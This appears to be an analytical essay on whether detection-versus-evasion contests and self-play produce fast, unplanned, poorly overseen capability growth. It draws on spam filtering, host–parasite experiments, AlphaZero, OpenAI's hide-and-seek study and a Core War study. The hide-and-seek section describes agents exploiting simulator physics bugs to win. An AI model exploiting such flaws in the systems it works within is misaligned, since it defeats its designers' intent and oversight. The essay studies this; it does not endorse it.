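# Adversarial co-evolution as a source of unplanned capability growth

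## What detection-versus-evasion contests are and what is claimed about them

In a detection-versus-evasion contest, one side repeatedly tries to identify something and the other keeps changing it to escape identification. Examples include spam filters against bulk mailers, antivirus programs against malware, and banks against card thieves.

In August 2002 the programmer Paul Graham published a design for a spam filter that scored each word in a message by how often it had appeared in earlier spam and in earlier legitimate mail. Some senders responded by misspelling telltale words, writing "V1agra" for "Viagra". A year later, *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) reported that his filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of .9848 and "V1agra" one of .9998. The misspelling made messages easier to catch because people sometimes mention Viagra in legitimate mail (in Graham's more than most, since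 much of it was about spam) but hardly ever spell it with a numeral. Senders had more success when they cut the message to a line of plain text and a link, and moved the sales pitch to a web site. Graham's filter still stopped over 99.7% of spam, but most of what it missed was now of this kind, and he proposed that filters should follow the link and score the site too.

Biologists call this pattern co-evolution: change in two populations or systems in which each adapts to the other's latest changes. It can run in at least two ways. In escalation both sides grow stronger against all opponents, past ones included. In cycling old strategies return in turn and neither side gains lasting ability; a trick dies out when filters learn it, filters stop looking for it, and it comes back. To an observer who only compares each year's filter with the same year's spam, the two can look identical. Suppose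 that three successive filters meet three successive years of spam, with these (invented) percentages caught:

| | Escalation: year 1 spam | year 2 spam | year 3 spam | Cycling: year 1 spam | year 2 spam | year 3 spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 filter | 90 | 80 | 70 | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Year 2 filter | 95 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Year 3 filter | 98 | 95 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 90 |

Each filter catches 90% of its own year's spam in both halves of the table, so only comparisons across years distinguish escalation from cycling. Under escalation, later filters catch more of any given year's spam, and any given filter catches less of the spam from later years. Under cycling, the year 3 filter is the same as the year 1 filter.

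### Classifiers and their two errors

The detecting side usually relies on a classifier, which assigns each item to a class, here "spam" or "not spam". *Email Spam Filtering*, a survey by Cormack (2008), distinguishes hard classifiers, which return only the class, from soft ones, which return a degree of likelihood, for instance from 0 (surely legitimate) to 1 (surely spam). Many filters combine the two by computing a score and blocking whatever scores above a threshold.

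A classifier produces a false positive when it flags an item it should let through, and a miss when it lets through an item it should flag. Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces misses but adds false positives, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both at once requires a better classifier.

How much this matters depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Graham found in *A Plan for Spam* that blocking every message containing the word "click" would stop 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. For 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, that means 203 misses and 12 lost letters. He also judged that for most users losing a legitimate message is about ten times as bad as receiving a spam. If a miss counts as 1 and a false positive as 10, the "click" rule has a total harm of 323, against 1,000 with no filter. A hypothetical stricter rule that caught 95% of spam but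 blocked 4% of legitimate mail would have a total harm of 450 (50 plus 400), making it a worse filter even though it detects more spam. Graham had roughly this experience with hand-written rules. The last few percent of spam were very hard to recognise, and tightening the rules brought more false positives. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, he argued that every filter should have an adjustable "knob" for balancing the two errors.

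Because of this trade-off, a spammer's disguise only has to be good enough that catching the message would mean blocking too much innocent mail. The same holds for a thief whose purchases resemble an honest customer's. Since opponents look for ways to exploit the trade-off, the classifier's errors do not behave like ordinary statistical noise. Graham attributed them partly to "a live human spammer working actively to defeat your filter". An error rate measured last month may therefore be a poor guide to next month's. Cormack points out that a sender can learn something about the filter even from seeing that the server accepted a message.

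Evasion also has limits, because spam has to carry what Cormack calls a payload, the advertisement, fraud or virus it was sent to deliver. A disguise that also hides the payload from the recipient defeats the purpose. Graham doubted that anyone could write a mortgage advertisement without words like "refinance", "lenders" and "mortgage", all of which scored above .96 in his filter.

### The Red Queen and the life-dinner argument

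The best-known theory of such contests comes from the study of extinction. In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen published "A New Evolutionary Law", based on the fossil records of many groups of organisms. He found that within a group, the probability of extinction did not depend on how long a species had existed (Solé, 2022, *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*). If a cohort starts with N₀ species, N₀e^(−λt) remain after time t, where λ is constant, so half of the remaining species disappear in each period of ln 2/λ. If adaptation made species safer, older species would be expected to go extinct less often. Van Valen proposed that they don't because a large part of any species' environment is other species, which are adapting too. He named this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must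 run as hard as she can to stay where she is.

*Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) describes a zero-sum game in which species evolve continually while their average relative fitness stays constant, which is closer to the opposite of runaway improvement. The paper distinguishes three forms of the process. In the fluctuating form, parasites adapt to common types of host, rare types gain the advantage, and the frequencies of both swing back and forth. In the escalatory form, each side pushes a trait further in one direction, as with toxicity and resistance to it, though the traits' drawbacks may halt or reverse the race. In the chase form, the victim keeps evolving something new and the exploiter keeps following, with no single scale on which either improves. The move from misspelled words to bare links can look like escalation, but it fits the chase at least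 as well, because the new spam was different and Graham's account doesn't show that it was better against every filter.

Biologists also dispute how much the Red Queen explains, and the law of constant extinction is itself controversial. In *Reining in the Red Queen*, Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013) built a simple evolutionary game with three species and found that all three adapted continuously in only a very small minority of outcomes. The rival Court Jester model explains evolution mainly by unpredictable changes in the physical environment. According to Solé, the Red Queen may dominate over short periods, while climate and geology matter more over long ones. A similar dispute exists in technology, where spam filters may improve because spammers force them to or because computers and statistical methods are improving for everybody.

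*Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) is the standard biological treatment of arms races. It describes how an adaptation in one lineage can provoke a counter-adaptation in another, and how this exchange can escalate in an unstable, runaway way. The escalation does not always continue. One lineage may drive the other extinct, one may reach an optimum from which the other cannot dislodge it, both may settle at a local optimum, or the race may cycle endlessly.

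They also asked which side should adapt faster. Their answer, the life-dinner principle, starts from a saying adapted from Aesop that the rabbit outruns the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. The passage quoted in Wiktionary's *life-dinner principle* shows that the argument is about selection rather than effort. A fox that loses a race can still breed, so mutations for slowness last longer among foxes than among rabbits. The attacker can also have the advantage. Frozen Evolution's *Life-dinner principle* applies the argument to parasites, which generally die if the host defeats them, while a defeated host usually loses only some fitness. Brockhurst and colleagues, by contrast, treat selection in most host–parasite pairs as roughly symmetrical, and expect sustained co-evolution mainly where selection has that symmetry.

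I would not lean on the principle very far outside biology.

A spammer loses almost nothing when a filter stops one message, since Cormack estimates that spam can be profitable even if only one recipient in ten thousand responds. But a spammer whose messages are all blocked goes out of business, while an email provider whose filter misses some spam is left with some dissatisfied customers. Which side has more to lose therefore depends on whether one considers single messages or whole firms. Companies, unlike foxes, can also decide to spend more after a defeat. The life-dinner principle concerns which side adapts faster, so it gives no estimate of how much both sides will improve.

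### Fast, unplanned and poorly overseen

Applied to technology, and to AI in particular, the arms-race idea is the claim that these contests produce gains in capability that are fast, unplanned and poorly overseen. Any one of these three descriptions can be false while the others are true. Capability here means what a system can do, measured by the tasks it completes, as distinct from what people use it for.

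Calling capability growth "fast" requires a comparison. The most direct is a frozen-opponent test, which holds one side fixed to measure how much of the other side's gain depends on an opponent that responds. If a system improves more against a responding opponent than against a frozen one, given the same time, resources and final test, the contest deserves some credit for the speed. If the gains are equal, or simply follow the general progress of computing, it does not. Experimenters can run such tests on microbes, or on programs that learn by self-play (training against themselves, their past versions or opponents trained alongside them). They can't hold the world's spammers fixed, so the evidence for historical cases has to come from comparisons across years like those in the table above. Rapid turnover of tricks is weak evidence, because cycling would produce it too. Cormack reports a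 common belief that filtering methods become obsolete as quickly as they are invented, but even if true, this describes only a rate of replacement.

An unplanned capability is an ability that the people who built or paid for a system did not specify or expect. A spammer's new trick may surprise the filter's designers and still be what the spammer intended. Good evidence that a capability was unplanned would be earlier specifications or forecasts that omit an ability later found in tests. Documents that name the ability in advance, or a record of successful prediction, would count against this. Graham's case includes such a prediction, since he described the short message with a link as the "spam of the future" before it became a regular sight in his inbox.

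Oversight is the power of people outside a project to learn what it can do and to limit or stop it. Contests could plausibly weaken oversight, because a defender who publishes how a detector works also informs the people trying to evade it. Commercial interest can weaken it too, and Cormack warns that filter vendors' self-interest may conflict with objective evaluation. But secrecy and self-interest are common in industries without an adversary. To blame the contest, one would need evidence that outsiders learn less, learn it later, or have less power to intervene than in comparable projects where nobody is trying to evade anything. Independent tests that outsiders can act on would be evidence against that claim. Openness also doesn't always defeat a defence, since Graham published his methods and even individual word scores, and his filter kept working.

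Evidence from biology can support only the first part of the claim. Hosts and parasites may show how quickly an opponent can drive adaptation, but they have no designers who could be surprised by it or regulators from whom it could be hidden.

### Three meanings of capability growth

"Capability growth" can mean a greater relative advantage over the opponent, more absolute skill at the contested task, or more general ability that is useful elsewhere. In the table, relative advantage is the share of spam that each filter catches from its own year, which stays constant. Absolute skill can be compared by testing different filters on the same spam. On year 1 spam, the catch rate rises from 90% to 98% under escalation but ends where it began under cycling. The table does not measure general ability, which would require testing the system on a task other than filtering mail.

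Catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on the scale of whole societies, depends on absolute skill and general ability. Relative advantage decides whether a particular attack gets past a particular defence, which can matter a great deal to the victim, but it makes no new kind of harm possible. A spammer who defeats every filter can still only do the damage that mail can do. Absolute skill can add to the risk when the contested task is itself dangerous. Two evenly matched teams that practise breaking into computers and keeping each other out may gain no advantage over each other for years, while both become able to break into a hospital that took no part in the contest. General ability extends the danger to tasks that neither side was contesting.

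A contest can also create demand for general ability without producing it. In 2003, Graham thought the one trick likely to beat his filter was rewriting spam in neutral language, and that software could not do this for spammers: "It would take AI to do that." Programs that rewrite text fluently appeared about two decades later, but they came from general work on language models rather than from spammers.

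## What experiments with hosts and parasites show

Biologists have run frozen-opponent tests on both microbes and computer programs that reproduce. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) uses programs, and its controls separate an opponent's effect from what would have happened without one.

### Parasites made of code

The experiment ran in Avida, a software environment in which small programs copy themselves one instruction at a time, with occasional errors. This copying produces the later generations without anyone writing them. Every instruction uses a processor cycle, so programs that get more cycles, or waste fewer, leave more copies.

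A host program obtained the resources it needed to reproduce by computing any of nine logic functions on binary numbers. The instruction set contained only one logic operation, NAND, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise, so a program had to build the other functions by combining NANDs. A function's complexity can be measured by the smallest number of NANDs needed to compute it. NOT needs one, AND two and OR three. XOR, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ, needs four, and EQU, which outputs 1 when they match, needs five. EQU was the hardest of the nine, and even the shortest program for it needs nearly 20 instructions that work together exactly.

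Parasites are also self-copying programs, but they run on cycles taken from a host. A parasite can infect a host only if they share at least one function, and it then takes 80% of the host's cycles. The function that feeds a host therefore also exposes it to parasites, and the host escapes by switching to another. In a detection-versus-evasion contest, the parasite would be the detector, since it has to match something about the host, and the host would be the evader.

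Hosts gained no more from performing a hard function, such as EQU, than an easy one, such as NOT, and EQU took more cycles to run. Zaman and colleagues started 50 populations with parasites and 50 without, each from a single host that could perform only NOT. They ran each population for 500,000 of Avida's time units, or roughly 8,000 generations at the first hosts' rate of reproduction. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of those without.

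Complexity also rose a little in the populations without parasites. No host could feed itself by performing a task simpler than NOT, so random changes could raise complexity but not lower it below that level. The paper compares this to Stephen Jay Gould's drunkard, who staggers at random outside a pub and ends up at the kerb because the pub wall blocks the other direction.

The 17 can be compared with an older Avida experiment, in which 23 of 50 populations reached EQU without parasites because the experimenters had rewarded organisms more for each harder function. The two set-ups differ too much to rank, but parasites were clearly not the only route to EQU, and rewards designed by a person worked at least about as well. Parasites made harder functions worth having when nobody had designed such rewards.

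### Removing one part of the contest at a time

In one control, Zaman and colleagues removed all the parasites halfway through. The hosts then lost much of their complexity and ended up far simpler than hosts that kept their parasites, though still more complex than hosts that had never had any.

In another control, the researchers exposed a new population of simple hosts to the mix of parasites present halfway through each run, when the parasites were already diverse. Each newborn parasite received a genome drawn at random from that mix instead of its parent's genome, so the parasites could multiply or die off but could not evolve. These hosts became more complex than hosts living alone but less complex than hosts whose parasites could evolve.

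Unlike live parasites, frozen ones neither respond to the hosts nor change at all. To separate these two differences, the researchers replayed the parasites from an earlier run, updating the mix every 1,000 time units to match the record. The new hosts therefore faced parasites that kept changing, but in response to the earlier run's hosts. Complexity again fell between the two extremes, so change alone did not account for the full effect.

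One weakness of the replay result is that hosts drove the replayed parasites extinct in 30 populations, including 12 whose parasites had also died out in the original run. Hosts with no parasites left are under no pressure from them, so some of the shortfall may come from the parasites' absence rather than their failure to respond to the hosts. The frozen-parasite result is better evidence because those parasites died out in only three of 49 populations and the hosts still fell short.

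Zaman and colleagues reject escalation, in which each side forces the other to become more complex, as a sufficient explanation for these results. The first new function to appear was nearly always NAND, which is exactly as simple as NOT, so the hosts' first move away from the parasites usually involved no increase in complexity. Avida's infection rules also don't favor any function over another. A host that performs only EQU is safe from a parasite that performs only NOT, and a host that performs only NOT is just as safe from a parasite that performs only EQU. The rules would allow the two sides to switch between NOT and NAND forever.

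A host that went back to an old function would run into parasites that could still use it, because individual parasites came to perform four or five functions, while most hosts performed only one. The parasite population kept its ability to infect kinds of host that it had met earlier and that had since become rare, which the paper calls a "memory". Only unused functions offered an escape, and once the easy ones had been used, most of the rest were hard.

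To check the explanation, the researchers used a "challenge" procedure from microbiology. They picked one mutant host that resisted the parasite, then one mutant parasite that could infect that host, then a host that resisted the new parasite, and so on for 50 rounds. Each step discarded everything except a single mutant, which removed most of the advantage of staying able to infect old hosts. In the 56 series that completed all 50 rounds, the hosts ended no more complex than hosts that had evolved without parasites, even though a count of the moves and countermoves would have shown a vigorous arms race. The procedure also removes competition within each population, so it does not test the effect of memory alone.

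Parasites also raised and maintained host complexity only up to a certain level. When the researchers began with hosts that could already perform EQU, complexity fell at first, as hosts escaped into simpler functions, and then settled at about the level that the other populations had risen to. The parasites, rather than the hosts, accumulated ability. A host that performs EQU isn't stronger in any general sense, since it gains no more than other hosts and any parasite with EQU can infect it.

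In hosts that had evolved with parasites, mutations that swapped one function for another in a single step were more than ten times as common as in hosts that had evolved alone. The difference remained, though smaller, when the researchers compared pairs of hosts that performed identical functions. The hosts that had evolved with parasites came from lineages that had repeatedly escaped them in time, and such lineages tend to have genomes that can easily mutate to escape again. Zaman and colleagues had not rewarded this ability to change, and they describe the process as unexpected.

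### The same test on living microbes

Most of the evidence from living organisms comes from phages, viruses that infect bacteria. *Experimental coevolution of species interactions* (Brockhurst and Koskella, 2013) describes how to hold one species in "evolutionary stasis" while its opponent evolves. At regular intervals, the experimenter discards the whole population of that species and replaces it with fresh stock of the original strain. When the bacteria are replaced in this way, only the phages keep evolving. Researchers have since applied the idea to language models trained to attack and defend against each other.

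In *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution*, Paterson, Vogwill and colleagues (2010) compared a phage called Φ2 evolving alongside the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* with the same phage evolving against fixed bacteria. The phage's genome changed twice as fast when both sides could evolve, according to Brockhurst and Koskella, and separate phage populations diverged almost ten times as much. The genes involved in infecting hosts changed fastest. These results are good evidence that a responding opponent speeds up evolution.

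The number of mutations is weaker evidence that the phage became more capable, because it measures only how much the genome changed, and a phage could accumulate mutations while merely keeping pace with changes in the bacteria. Two other findings suggest some gain in capability. In Paterson's phages, genetic divergence was associated with differences in the range of bacteria they could infect. In other work on Φ2, phages that had co-evolved with a particular host had broader host ranges than phages that had gained the ability to infect it through a spontaneous mutation, because a broad range depended on several mutations accumulated over repeated rounds of co-evolution.

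Phage lambda is the usual example of a parasite evolving an entirely new ability. It infects the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* by attaching to LamB, a protein on the bacterium's surface. In 2012 Justin Meyer and colleagues reported that after the bacteria became resistant by making less LamB, lambda evolved to use a different protein, OmpF, in about a quarter of their laboratory populations. The new ability requires four mutations in one of lambda's genes.

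In *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes* (2022), Gupta, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues tested whether the bacteria's response had been necessary. They built hundreds of lambda variants carrying different combinations of ten mutations and measured how well they grew on the original bacteria and on resistant ones. They then used these measurements to simulate lambda's evolution, filling the gaps with averages of neighbouring variants. Lambda reached OmpF more often when the simulation switched from original to resistant bacteria partway through than when it kept to either kind. This was true for all nine switch timings they tried, and the difference was significant in seven. Stored samples from one of the 2012 populations were consistent with this result. The first mutation on the path to OmpF gave an advantage only on the original bacteria,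 and the next step gave one only on resistant bacteria.

The team also reran the experiment itself. Lambda evolved the ability to use OmpF in three of 12 populations that started with ordinary bacteria, which were free to evolve resistance, and in none of 12 that started with bacteria that were already resistant. If the starting bacteria made no difference, all three successes would still fall in the first group about one time in nine, but the growth measurements make the result more persuasive. It also adds to the findings from the Avida controls. An opponent that is strong from the start can be worse for innovation than one that becomes strong along the way, because the early steps help only against the weaker version.

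### Why many of these races stop

Evidence of this kind makes sustained arms races look more common than they are if one ignores the many that end early. In *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, Koskella and Brockhurst (2014) count one cycle as bacteria evolving resistance and the phage then evolving to overcome it. Early laboratory pairings, most of them with *E. coli* B, lasted between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles. They ended when the bacteria evolved resistance that the phage could not evolve to overcome.

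Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin explained this by an asymmetry in the mutations each side needs. A bacterium becomes resistant by losing or altering the surface molecule to which the phage attaches, and many different mutations can cause this. The phage must then bind to the altered molecule or to a different one, and few mutations allow that. *The Molecular and Genetic Basis of Repeatable Coevolution* describes this asymmetry in detail in *E. coli* and phage T3. Mutations in the bacteria disable an enzyme that helps build the attachment site, whereas the phage's tail fibre must change shape in one specific way.

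Lenski and Levin also estimated how often the phage would produce a suitable mutant, as Dennehy (2012) reports in *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* For a 15-millilitre culture with a million phages per millilitre, they put the rate for the whole population at 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The expected wait is therefore 62,500 hours, or a little over seven years.

This asymmetry differs from the one in the life-dinner principle, which compares how much each side loses by being beaten. A phage that cannot infect a host leaves no offspring, which is the greatest loss possible, but it still fails because the mutation it needs very rarely occurs.

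Researchers disagree about how general the constraint is. *The Zoetrope effect in phage evolution*, a review from 2026, describes true reciprocal co-evolution as rare in the laboratory, while Koskella and Brockhurst call sustained co-evolution common, though not universal. Differences between strains probably explain part of the disagreement. *E. coli* B had spent decades in laboratories and has known defects in a molecule that many phages attach to, and its phages had become specialists on that strain. Pairs with bacteria taken more recently from the wild have sustained co-evolution better. Dennehy notes that researchers observed at least four cycles in a six-month culture of a marine bacterium and its phage. Some bacteria also defend themselves with CRISPR, a system that recognises stretches of a phage's DNA. This defence reverses the asymmetry, because the bacterium has to match the phage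 exactly and the phage only has to change.

The best-studied long race, between *P. fluorescens* and Φ2, did not keep escalating either. For the first 200 to 250 bacterial generations, the bacteria evolved to resist more and more phages, and the phages to infect more and more bacteria. Then both ranges levelled off, and the coevolution turned into cycling. Koskella and Brockhurst attribute this mainly to the disadvantages of being a generalist. Resistance to many phages requires changes to surface molecules that the bacterium needs for other purposes, and phages that infect many hosts seem to grow more slowly. The mutations had not run out. Dennehy points out that some populations contained bacteria that resisted every phage, and phages that infected every bacterium, but these types did not take over.

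### Conditions for sustained growth

These results suggest four conditions under which a contest keeps producing new abilities: an opponent that responds, a memory of past opponents, room for new strategies, and general abilities that don't carry too large a disadvantage. No experiment has varied all four, and much of the evidence from living organisms comes from one bacterium and one phage, so these conditions are better treated as things to look for in other contests than as a law.

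The need for an opponent that responds has the most direct support. In both Avida and Φ2, the gain against a fixed opponent was smaller, though not zero. The lambda populations that began with resistant bacteria suggest that the opponent must also change slowly enough for the other side to keep up. In nature, a species may not even keep the same opponent. *Bacteria–phage (co)evolution is constrained in a synthetic community across multiple bacteria–phage pairs* followed several species of bacteria, each with its phage, and only one pair lasted eight weeks both alone and among the other species.

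Memory of past opponents prevents a return to old strategies by making them useless. In Avida, this memory arose by itself because many kinds of host persisted side by side and parasites that could infect several of them did well. Designers can also add it deliberately, as in self-play for Core War, a game between computer programs, where they keep earlier programs as opponents.

A host or parasite has room for new strategies when it can still evolve ones that its opponent does not yet counter. Avida's hosts had only nine functions available. Lambda had a second protein within reach, and Koskella and Brockhurst report that an extensive arms race between lambda and *E. coli* B began only after the phage evolved the ability to use it. More varied opponents drove the hosts' evolution in Avida, but they can also reduce the room for new strategies. Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022),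 in *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, grew *P. fluorescens* for 12 days with either of two nearly identical versions of the phage Φ2, and each version produced an arms race. With both versions present, the bacteria quickly became resistant but stopped improving after day 4, while the phages kept getting better at infecting them. This is probably because mutations that protect against both versions are rarer or reduce the bacteria's fitness more.

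How much fitness an organism loses by keeping old abilities while adding new ones depends on its surroundings. In *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps*, Harrison, Laine and colleagues (2013) grew the bacterium *P. fluorescens* and the phage Φ2 in full-strength broth and in broth diluted to a tenth. In the rich broth, both evolved faster and ended with broader resistance and broader infectivity. Separate cultures showed that poor broth slowed evolution by keeping successful new bacterial strains from taking over. In rich broth, such a strain took over within an average of 3.5 transfers to fresh broth when phages were present and 6.6 when they were absent. In poor broth, no strain took over in ten transfers, with or without phages. Alternating between rich and poor broth at every transfer also slowed coevolution, apparently because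 the poor broth returned before a resistant strain could finish spreading. Brockhurst and Koskella report that in soil, where resistance reduces the bacteria's fitness far more than in broth, the same bacterium and phage cycled from early on without first going through an escalating phase.

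## Self-play in games and simulated worlds

Whether two species keep producing new abilities depends partly on luck, such as whether a suitable mutation exists and how nutrient-rich the broth is. Programmers who train game-playing software through self-play leave less to chance. They decide which opponents a program trains against, can bring back any past version as an opponent, and can repeat the contest millions of times.

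### The loop and the choice of opponents

A policy is a rule for choosing the next move in any position. Self-play builds a series of policies, π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on, in a loop:

1. Start with a policy π₀, which may do no better than move at random.
2. Choose opponents from the policies stored so far, and give each a weight that sets how often it plays.
3. Play many games against them, adjusting a new policy so that moves that led to wins become more frequent.
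4. When the new policy stops improving, store it and return to step 2.

The aim of step 3 is the policy with the highest expected payoff against the chosen opponents. Let u(π, πᵢ) be the average payoff of policy π against the stored policy πᵢ, counting 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and let wᵢ be the weight on πᵢ. The next policy is then the π that maximises

w₀u(π, π₀) + w₁u(π, π₁) + … + wₜu(π, πₜ),

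where the weights add up to 1. Real training only gets near this maximum.

The simplest form of self-play trains the learner only against its latest version. Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) present the self-play algorithm this way in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. This keeps the opponent close to the learner in strength, but the learner can forget how to beat older versions. Fictitious self-play protects against forgetting by weighting all past versions equally, but the learner then plays more and more games against opponents it beat long ago.

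Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, use a weighted population of policies. The programmers play the stored policies against each other, enter the results in a table and compute a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of policies that no policy in the table can beat on average. The proportions in the mixture become the weights, so a policy that others have made obsolete gets a weight of zero. Filling the table takes work, since 10 stored policies make 45 pairings and 100 make 4,950. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) report in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* that successful self-play programs generally train against as large and varied a set of older policies as possible.

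### Opponents of suitable difficulty

To show why a learner needs an opponent, Leibo and colleagues imagine someone alone at a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and anyone who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player alternates with the first, placing white stones, the task becomes Go, a game that people have studied for thousands of years. Leibo and colleagues use the term autocurriculum for a series of challenges that learners create for each other by adapting. Nobody has to design the next challenge, because an opponent's new strategy makes the learner's old one less effective, which gives the learner a reason to change.

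Self-play also matches the difficulty of the exercise to the learner. A beginner who loses every game to a champion gets the same result whatever moves it tries, so the results can't show which moves were better. In information theory, the result of a game that the learner has a 50% chance of winning carries, on average, one bit of information, while the result of a game with a 1% chance carries about 0.08 bits. An opponent of equal strength keeps the chance near 50% as both improve. A policy that plays against a copy of itself can also learn to exploit its own errors and then to correct them.

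In the 1990s, the backgammon program TD-Gammon used self-play to reach the level of human experts. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had first learned from human games, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. Its successor AlphaGo Zero used no human games and won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee. AlphaZero then learned three games the same way, starting each time from the rules and random play, and beat a leading program in each: Stockfish at chess, Elmo at shogi (Japanese chess) and AlphaGo Zero at Go. In each position, a neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search looked further ahead from those suggestions. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and the game's final result.

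Some chess openings that AlphaZero often played midway through training had disappeared by the end. Leibo and colleagues presume that these openings proved inferior, so AlphaZero probably was not cycling between strategies. DeepMind had set out to build a strong player, but the way AlphaZero played surprised people. For example, it sacrificed pieces for a better position, and these sacrifices went on to influence professional chess.

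### Hide-and-seek

In a study at OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put two teams of simulated agents in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each moment the hiders received a reward of 1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but no reward depended on doing so. Six strategies appeared in turn, at roughly these points in training:

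| Games played | Side | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Both | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock it |
| 100 million | Seekers | Climb a ramp and jump into the shelter |
| 110 million | Hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the arena first |
| 380 million | Seekers | Climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
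| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building |

The designers had not foreseen the last two stages. Quanta Magazine reported that they had predicted the hiding, chasing and shelters, and Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the final stage. Riding a box, which the team named "box surfing", was possible because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and held on to it could move them both. Hiders also learned to flee the play area behind a shield of boxes, and agents exploited errors in the simulated physics. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't known some of the strategies were possible in its environment.

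Box surfing is a clear case of an unplanned capability by the definition used so far, but it is useless outside that simulator. I think it matters more as a warning about contests in which the environment is a computer system, because much of hacking is finding behaviour that a system's designers did not intend.

The hiders' rewards kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all. Because a side can gain a skill while its rewards fall, the score of a contest is a poor measure of what either side can do.

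To test whether the agents' skills carried over to other tasks, Baker and colleagues retrained them on five new tasks in the same simulated world. They compared them with agents that started from scratch and with agents that had practised alone, earning rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks. They did slightly worse than the solitary agents at remembering how many boxes had passed behind a wall. They also learned to build a shelter around a cylinder a little more slowly than agents starting from scratch, despite having built shelters for millions of games. The contest had therefore produced little general ability. Because the solitary agents had no opponent, the comparison doesn't show how far the seekers would have got against hiders that never changed.

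Progress depended on the opponents, but also on the scale of training and the variety of the arena. With small batches of training data, the agents never reached the stage of locking ramps, and with less variation in the arena, fewer strategies appeared. Baker and colleagues doubted that the game as built would produce a seventh stage.

### Winning without improving

Rock-paper-scissors shows how a learner can win every round of training without getting better at the game. Suppose the first policy always plays rock. If each new policy trains only against the latest one, the second will always play paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each new policy beats its predecessor every time, so a chart of those results would show only wins. But against the three possible moves, each has one win, one loss and one draw, for an average score of zero, the same as the first policy.

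Giving equal weight to all past policies slows the cycle. The second policy still plays paper. Against an even mix of rock and paper, paper averages 0.5, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the third policy also plays paper, and scissors doesn't draw level with paper until the next round. The runs of each move get longer, and the mix of all stored policies approaches one third of each move. No opponent can beat that mix on average, but the newest policy alone is still as easy to beat as before.

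PSRO reaches the same mix sooner. When the table holds only rock and paper, the equilibrium is all paper, so the next policy plays scissors. Once scissors is added, the equilibrium is one third each, and the search ends because no new policy can average more than zero against that mix.

Balduzzi and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption of transitivity, namely that a policy that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. At the other extreme they define a cyclic game, in which every player's payoff averages zero over all opponents. Most real games mix the two. Suppose that three players have these (invented) average payoffs per game:

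| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.2 |

The averages can serve as ratings of transitive skill. A's rating is 0.4 higher than C's, yet C beats A by 0.1, so C has a cyclic advantage of 0.5 over A. Subtracting the rating differences from the other two results leaves A with the same advantage over B, and B with the same advantage over C, which is rock-paper-scissors again. C is the best of the three to play against A, even though it has the lowest rating.

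*A-PSRO* (2023) repeats a comparison from earlier research that likens the structure of such games to a spinning top. The top's height represents transitive skill, and its width represents the range of strategies that beat each other in cycles. In this picture, the top narrows towards the tip, so cycles should matter less among very strong players. However, Leibo and colleagues cite an analysis that still found cyclic relations between versions of AlphaGo and an older Go program, Zen.

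### Programs that fight in Core War

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much remembering past opponents helps. The experiments used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors share one simulated computer memory and try to crash each other. Memory holds both instructions and data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's code or its own. Some warriors scatter a fatal instruction through memory, some copy themselves to many places, and some search for the opponent before attacking.

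The language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote the warriors and proposed changes to them, and a simulator tested each result. At every moment of a battle, the surviving warriors share a fixed number of points. In a duel worth two points, a warrior that destroys its opponent halfway through gets 1.5 and the opponent gets 0.5. The search also sorted warriors by how many parallel processes they started and how much memory they used, and kept the best of each type. The search found weaker warriors without this sorting.

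The first experiment held the opponent fixed. For each of 294 warriors written by people, Kumar and colleagues ran a separate 1,000-step search for a program to beat it. Together the evolved warriors defeated or tied 283 of the 294, or 96.3%, and defeated 89.1% outright. But a single evolved warrior defeated or tied only 27.9% on average, because the search had mostly produced specialists, each fitted to the one opponent it had faced. They were still far better than the warriors the language model wrote without any search, which each defeated an average of 1.7% of the human-written programs. The best of eight such attempts covered 22.1%.

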